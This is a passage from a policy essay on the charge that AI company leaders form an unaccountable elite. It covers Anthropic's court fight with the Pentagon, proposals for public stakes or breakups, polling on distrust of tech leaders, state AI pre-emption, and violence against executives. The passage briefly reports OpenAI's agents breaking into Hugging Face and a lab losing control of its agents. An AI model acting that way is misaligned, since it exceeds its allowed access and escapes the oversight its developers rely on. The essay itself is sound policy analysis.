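- **Weapons.** Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own. He had offered to help improve it.

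The first reason is political and the second is mostly technical. A manufacturer is giving expert advice when it says its product will fail in a certain use. If it says a legal use is incompatible with democracy, it may be right, but it is making a judgment that voters and legislators normally make.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. Hegseth then made the elite-power charge against Anthropic almost word for word in a post. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. He accused the company of hiding behind effective altruism while trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

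Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so most customers could carry on as before.

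### What the courts decided

Anthropic brought two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. They have had opposite results so far.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

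Michael's own emails made this harder to believe. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, he wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas. Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a fair process.

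A week later, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

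The same judges had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

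### An unaccountable elite or a check on the state?

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute argues that Anthropic behaved like an unaccountable elite. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Americans can't vote out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president who fights a war badly.

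The best evidence for this view is a sworn statement by Michael. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If a swarm of drones were approaching a base at night and only an autonomous weapon could react quickly enough, it would be absurd for the commander to have to call the company first.

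Anthropic's defenders see the company as a check on state power. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al., 2026) supports the company on behalf of a free-speech group, a digital rights group, a libertarian think tank and others. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, who is now at OpenAI, also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Thayer's institute was the only outside group to support the government in the appeals court.

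If a government can force any company to supply the means to watch everyone, the company's owners don't threaten the government, but citizens have lost a protection. Anthropic refused openly and accepted the consequences, much like an officer who refuses an order, although the officer risks prison and Anthropic mainly risked a contract. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Its competitors have reason to worry too. The trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

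A supplier's veto depends mainly on whether the customer can replace it. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI took the business. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond them. On these facts, Anthropic had much less than a veto. It was also a weak check on the government, which could use another company's model for whatever Claude's terms forbade.

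The answer would change if one company moved far ahead of the rest. A refusal by the only supplier of the best AI could determine how a country fights, even if the supplier had good reasons. That company could also use its position for worse purposes than protecting Americans from surveillance.

Thayer's principle also depends on a legislature that does its job. "All lawful uses" is a reasonable demand when Congress has considered a use and allowed it, but Congress never debated what AI could do with the records the government buys. Congress could settle both restrictions by banning, permitting or limiting these uses, so that neither Amodei nor Hegseth would have to decide. Until it does, Hegseth's position gives a lot of power to whoever runs the Pentagon.

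The dispute also shows how much power the government has over a company in which it owns no stake. Agencies from the Treasury to NASA began cutting off Anthropic within days of a social media post, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But although the government could hurt Anthropic badly, it could not make the company obey. Anthropic survived, won one of its two cases and sold shares to the public in the same year.

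### A public share in the companies

By the summer Trump was considering US government stakes in AI companies. On 5 June he told reporters about ideas for giving away "pieces" of them so that the public would become "a partner with the companies", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. Fortune (2026) reported the same week that Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, had been warning other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake.

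Trump was less definite in an interview with *TIME* on 28 September, published on 1 October. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that he said no when asked whether he would nationalise the leading laboratories. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chip maker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He said the government had made about $60 billion from its 10 per cent stake in Intel. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

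Trump had eaten dinner with Amodei the night before the interview, two days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. He told *TIME* that he liked Amodei and that Amodei's views differed from how the media portrayed them. In February he had called the people running Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". A company whose treatment can change this much with the president's mood has good reason to please him, whether or not he owns shares in it.

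A public stake would spread the companies' wealth more than control over them. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, 5 per cent would be worth about $88 billion. At OpenAI, where the foundation appoints the directors, a shareholder with 5 per cent couldn't remove Altman. The stake would also give the government a reason to regulate the companies less strictly, since fines and delays would reduce the value of its shares. Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund has the same problem, though independent trustees with a duty to citizens might handle it better than a president who is also the companies' customer and regulator.

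### Break them up or bring them together?

AI Now wants the government to break up the big technology companies, and Bannon sometimes does too. A breakup could speed up the AI race. The September call to slow down needed a handful of leaders to agree, and getting 20 to agree would be harder.

If reckless releases are the main worry, fewer AI companies are better, even though that concentrates power. Suppose each company has a 10 per cent chance each year of releasing something disastrous because it is in a hurry. With five independent companies, the annual risk of at least one such release is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, and with ten it is about 65 per cent. These figures leave out the pressure of competition, which would raise the risk further.

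Now suppose the main worry is that whoever controls the best AI will try to use it to rule, and that each owner has a 10 per cent chance of being that sort of person. With one owner, there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody with comparable AI will resist. With five, nobody will resist only if all five are that sort of person, and the chance of that is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Real owners influence one another and might conspire, so the true figure would be higher, but adding owners still reduces this danger. Having only one company is therefore the most dangerous arrangement if its owner is a tyrant, even though it is the safest against accidents.

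Governments have more choices than these two extremes:

| Remedy | Who would control the best AI | What it would help with | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud computing from AI laboratories | Mostly the same laboratories | Dependence on a few giants | Laboratories might struggle to pay for computing |
| Split up the laboratories | More companies | One owner dominating the rest | The race |
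| Take a public stake | The same companies | Private owners keeping all the gains | The state would profit from what it regulates |
| Merge the laboratories into one private project | Its managers and whoever supervises them | The race at home | No domestic rival could expose an abuse |
| Nationalise them | The president, unless Congress arranged otherwise | Rule by unelected owners | One authority would control both AI and the army |

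Separating cloud computing from the laboratories avoids much of the dilemma. If Google had to sell its cloud business, AI companies would depend less on a rival for their computers, but no new laboratory would join the race. Splitting Google DeepMind itself could create two leading developers instead of one, because both halves could keep a copy of its best model.

Merging or nationalising the companies would end the race among Americans but not the one with China, so the people running the single project might still feel pressure to hurry. It would also rule out the kind of refusal that Anthropic made. Someone inside a government laboratory who objected to surveillance could resign or complain to Congress, but no separate company could refuse the work and sue. Researchers who study coups fear this arrangement for similar reasons.

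Having several developers, all bound by the same law, looks better than either extreme. Rivals could expose one another's misconduct, and common limits would reduce the advantage of being reckless. But the government would have to be able to enforce those limits without using them against its critics. Trump opposes regulation because he thinks it could put companies out of business, yet his administration tried to shut one company out of federal work after it publicly disagreed with him.

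### Findings that would settle it

The most important thing to watch is the gap between the best model and its nearest rivals, including unreleased models. The case that companies are gaining the power to rule would become much stronger if using AI to do AI research extended one company's lead from months to years, and weaker if open-weight models stayed close behind for several more years. Outsiders can measure the gap only between released models, which is another reason to let inspectors see unreleased ones.

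To find out whether AI is moving power from workers to owners, economists would need to compare similar firms that adopted AI early and late. If pay fell as a share of income only at the early adopters, while their output grew, that would be good evidence that it is. A similar fall at both would suggest a cause that predates AI.

The full appeals court could settle part of the question about governments. If it upheld the designation, a future president could more easily punish any supplier that refused a lawful but troubling use. If it sided with Anthropic, companies would have more freedom to refuse, and the Pentagon would have a stronger reason to keep several suppliers. A vote in Congress on the two restrictions would be more informative than either ruling, because it would show whether elected representatives are willing to make decisions they have so far left to a chief executive and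 a defence secretary.

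## What the charge does to public opinion, law and personal safety

Members of Congress are more likely to make those decisions themselves if voters press them to, and voters distrust the people who run technology companies. In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only 33 per cent of American adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interests, a lower share than for any other group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*).

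Distrusting AI companies is much milder than believing their leaders are unaccountable elites seeking godlike power. Many people think a car company will cut corners on safety without suspecting its chief executive of seeking power over them.

### Who distrusts AI leaders, and how much

Two groups that campaign against the power of technology companies have published polls on the subject. Demand Progress released *National AI Toplines* (2025), and the Tech Oversight Project released a set of Morning Consult results (2026). Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general. CNBC and Generation Lab asked young adults about nine executives by name, according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026).

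| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answer | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Do you trust AI companies "to adequately prioritize safety"? | 70% distrust them, 12% trust them | Distrust: Democrats 78%, independents 75%, Republicans 58% |
| Tech Oversight Project, January 2026 | 1,801 people | What is your opinion of Sam Altman? | 26% favourable, 30% unfavourable, 44% no opinion | – |
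| Gallup, 2026 | Americans | Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 | Republicans trust them most |
| Wilkins, August 2026 | Over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | Don't trust: Karp 81%, Thiel 79%, Zuckerberg 71%, Musk 70%, Altman 69% | – |

Altman looks far more unpopular in the CNBC poll than in the Morning Consult one. Age explains some of the difference, since Gallup found that trust among people under 30 fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year. The answer options may explain more. Nearly half of Morning Consult's respondents had no opinion of Altman, and people asked whether they trust a stranger tend to say no. Alex Karp of Palantir, who is much less famous than Musk, did worse than him in the CNBC poll, so some of the 81 per cent probably don't know who Karp is. Zuckerberg's unpopularity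 is better informed, since 49 per cent disliked him in the Morning Consult poll and only 18 per cent had no opinion.

Democrats distrust the companies more than Republicans do, and the parties' opinions of AI itself may be moving apart. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats had come to see AI more positively over the past year. Hawley and Bannon are therefore making their case to the party that trusts the companies more, though most Republican voters also doubt that the companies put safety first.

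People on the left are also more likely to believe in a corrupt elite. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a firm that works for Democrats, includes a December 2025 survey of 6,265 people. Asked to choose, 64 per cent said things in America are "rigged for the elite" and 26 per cent said they are mostly fair. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 88 per cent chose "rigged", compared with 41 per cent of Trump voters.

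The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, has come closest to polling on the charge itself. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Among the voters, 44 per cent agreed with Hawley that AI is "operating to install a rich and powerful elite". By comparison, 60 per cent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment, and 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created. But Hawley began his statement by saying that AI is against the working man, so some people who agreed may have been thinking about their jobs.

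Voters object to AI leaders' political role more clearly than they endorse any theory about the leaders' aims. The Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that voters want technology chief executives to stay out of politics entirely, by 54 per cent to 15.

### Fear of the machine

People have reasons to fear AI that do not depend on their opinion of its makers. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and the most common fears were job loss (64 per cent) and becoming mentally dependent on AI (56 per cent). Blue Rose found that 69 per cent expected smarter-than-human AI to be mostly harmful. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, 26 per cent viewed AI favourably and 46 per cent unfavourably. The Washington Times (2026) reported that only Iran was less popular among the subjects the poll asked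 about.

Some people distrust the executives without sharing the main fear about the technology. In the CNBC poll, 69 per cent didn't trust Altman but only 45 per cent expected AI to hurt their careers, so at least 24 per cent distrusted him without expecting that harm. Distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans had used it to research something they were curious about, up from 37 per cent a year earlier.

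Distrust of AI companies' owners and fear of losing work to AI call for different policies. A new chief executive or a public stake in the company might satisfy someone who only distrusts the owners, but neither would help a bookkeeper who expects software to replace her no matter who owns it.

### Which messages move people

Campaigners have tested messages about AI, mostly to find out which ones work for them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, then those about children. Messages about extinction did worst. Those about inequality, the theme closest to the elite-power charge, also did badly, except among people aged 25 to 34.

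This method ranks the messages but doesn't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade people who had never thought about the subject, and the top-ranked one might only repeat what people already believed. Someone can also complain about inequality without accusing anybody of wanting to rule.

Blaming billionaires did better in Britain. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 for *UK Compass*, and 68 per cent said AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Most supporters of Reform, a right-wing populist party, preferred regulation presented as reining in the power of technology billionaires to a pro-business alternative. It was the only framing tested that appealed to both Reform and Green voters. But respondents were choosing between two descriptions, so a majority for one shows only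 that they preferred it to that particular alternative. In a separate test of five policy messages, people rated each from 0 to 100 as they listened. The highest-rated messages named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans reacted to a script about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For August, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Both sides then found catastrophic risk much more plausible, and many participants were horrified. The groups were small and the script changed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, it suggests a problem for populists who quote executives'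 predictions, because listeners who learn to distrust the executives may stop believing the predictions.

Blue Rose used the strongest method, testing more than 1,000 political videos in randomised survey experiments. It concluded that "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than other topics did, but its slides plot each video's effect as a dot and give no average. Besides an attack on an elite, the sample script includes a prediction that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, a promise of a guaranteed job and free health care, and a line about opponents, "They work for the bots." Viewers might have liked any of these. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, complains that the jobs figure has no credible basis and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The accusation is harsh, but if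 a campaign won votes with that figure, the result would show little about what voters think of AI leaders.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the elite-power charge. An experiment could do so by giving three groups the same facts about AI and the same proposed law, such as compulsory outside audits. One group would also read that the danger comes from a few unelected executives who want to rule, and another that it comes from a race no company can leave. The third would read nothing more. The researchers would then ask all three groups whether they supported the law, whether they thought AI might escape its makers' control, and whether replacing the executives would solve the problem.

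Such an experiment would need about 13,000 people. If about half the public supports audits, researchers need roughly 4,400 people in each of three groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two of them. Adding versions about jobs, children and extinction would double the total. The result might disappoint populists, because on other subjects populist wording tends to persuade people who already support the speaker and put off many who don't.

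### The fight over state AI laws

Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to have Congress override state AI laws with federal law. They first put a ten-year ban on state regulation in Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Hawley later boasted of defeating the ban. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in the autumn. Trump then signed an executive order telling David Sacks and the head of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress, as Toscano and Stone recount.

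The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats opposed the ban, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it. This gave a few populist senators a great deal of power, and Bannon campaigned against the ban from outside the Senate.

But Republicans had other reasons to oppose it. Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it, saying it could let Big Tech go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Only her point about conservatives resembles the elite-power charge. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and a law against using AI to imitate artists' voices. Governors and state attorneys general, many of them Republicans, were also defending their own right to make and enforce laws.

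Voters' views of pre-emption don't settle which reason mattered most. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which opposes pre-emption, polled voters on it three times in 2025, with samples of 1,000 to 2,000. For their 2026 survey, Toscano and Stone ran a randomised experiment. Each person heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one position on AI, such as supporting limits on state laws, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the most Republican states, voters of both parties said they were much less likely to vote for a Republican who backed pre-emption, but this large effect did not appear elsewhere.

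This gives a Republican senator from such a state a practical reason to vote no, although Toscano and Stone advise being sceptical of what people say about changing their vote. The finding doesn't show that the voters were thinking about oligarchs. In the same survey, about 80 per cent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62 per cent wanted states to be free to regulate AI. Someone who cared only about children, or only about states' rights, would also have opposed pre-emption.

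The charge probably helped to defeat pre-emption by making it harder for a few Republicans to side with the industry, though it's impossible to say whether pre-emption would have failed anyway. The charge has had less effect on the laws that passed. The new state laws cover safety plans, incidents and audits, and don't address who owns or controls a company. Bills aimed directly at oligarchs, such as Sanders's tax on AI companies' stock, have not become law. Hawley's most successful bill, which passed committee 22–0, is about children.

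AI is also a lower priority for voters than many other issues. Early in 2026 Blue Rose ranked it 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other in a year. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens. That favours the companies, unless a proposal gives angry voters something specific to stop, as pre-emption did.

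### Should safety advocates use the charge?

Some people who worry mainly about misalignment are willing to work with populists. The Future of Life Institute did so when it put Sanders and Bannon on the same stage in September. One reason is that warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement, while anger at technology billionaires already exists in both parties. Another is that a law requiring outside tests of AI models would help against accidents regardless of why people voted for it.

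Trippenbach and colleagues also want a broad movement, but would build it on concerns about jobs and children. They compare it to environmentalism, in which campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually combined into a lasting political cause. They hope that anger over chatbots and suicide, for example, will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe. They warn that it could instead produce "superficial or populist fixes", such as age limits on chatbots or symbolic bans, after which the public loses interest. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has argued against building any AI safety movement, and they agree with him in opposing one devoted only to catastrophic risk.

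An essay in Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates* suggests that advocates may not get to choose whether opposition to AI companies turns populist. It describes a public that dislikes the companies, thinks only the wealthy profit and wants regulation but doesn't expect to get it, and calls this "a textbook setup for a populist backlash". On this view, writers on AI governance are too optimistic when they expect an angry public to ask politely for sensible checks.

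The charge is risky for safety advocates partly because it treats a structural problem as a personal one. If the trouble is that Altman or Musk is a bad man, replacing him looks like a solution. OpenAI's board tried to replace Altman in November 2023, and most of the staff threatened to continue their work at Microsoft. A new chief executive would still face the same investors and rivals. Forethought's researchers avoid this mistake by asking what anyone in the job could do.

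The charge can also distract people from misalignment. AI can help an oligarch rule only if it obeys him, so people who hear mostly about oligarchs may assume that making AI obey is easy. They might then be satisfied if the government took over the companies, although a government laboratory could lose control of its agents just as OpenAI did. The Engagious script shows that a message can address both dangers. It warned that people could use AI to control others and that AI itself could be a threat, and it persuaded both conservatives and liberals. However, its most persuasive part was a real accident that nobody had planned.

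Critics can't always leave individuals out, because some of the structures are built around one person. SpaceX's other shareholders, for example, can't dismiss Musk. A campaigner could name him, describe the voting rights that protect him and propose a law to change them, without guessing at his dreams of immortality. This would also follow the pattern that worked best in Britain, which was to identify someone responsible, a consequence and a remedy.

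### Threats and violence

Blaming AI leaders personally matters more when some people are willing to attack them. Police say a Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026. At his court appearance on 8 July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details about his mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

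Police also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. Such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

A preliminary hearing decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so in July no court had yet tested the accusation or established a motive. Questions about the defendant's mental health make it even less safe to assume the motive was political.

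Staff have also faced threats. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after a warning that a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI wanted to harm employees. The alleged threat is connected to opposition to AI, but not necessarily to the charge that AI company leaders seek godlike power, because Stop AI's main complaint is that the technology could kill everyone.

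The timing of the April attack doesn't justify blaming Bannon, Carlson or anyone else for it. People publicly say hostile things about Altman every week, so an attack on any date would have closely followed some of them. Evidence of influence would have to come from the accused man's messages, writings or testimony. Even then, prosecutors would need to distinguish anger at an elite from fear of human extinction, or from a private delusion that happened to involve a famous man.

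Speakers can still consider how people might act on their words. Listeners who sincerely believe that AI leaders are about to enslave humanity, and that no court or legislature can stop them, will think lawful remedies are useless. Hawley and Sanders avoid this by saying that Congress can still act. Bannon's talk of demons and horsemen of the apocalypse is riskier, though he too asks the government to act, in his case the president, rather than private citizens.

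Violence would also make the companies harder to hold to account. Altman wouldn't tell Carlson who writes ChatGPT's moral rules because he didn't want to expose his team, and a firebomb at his house makes that refusal much easier to defend.
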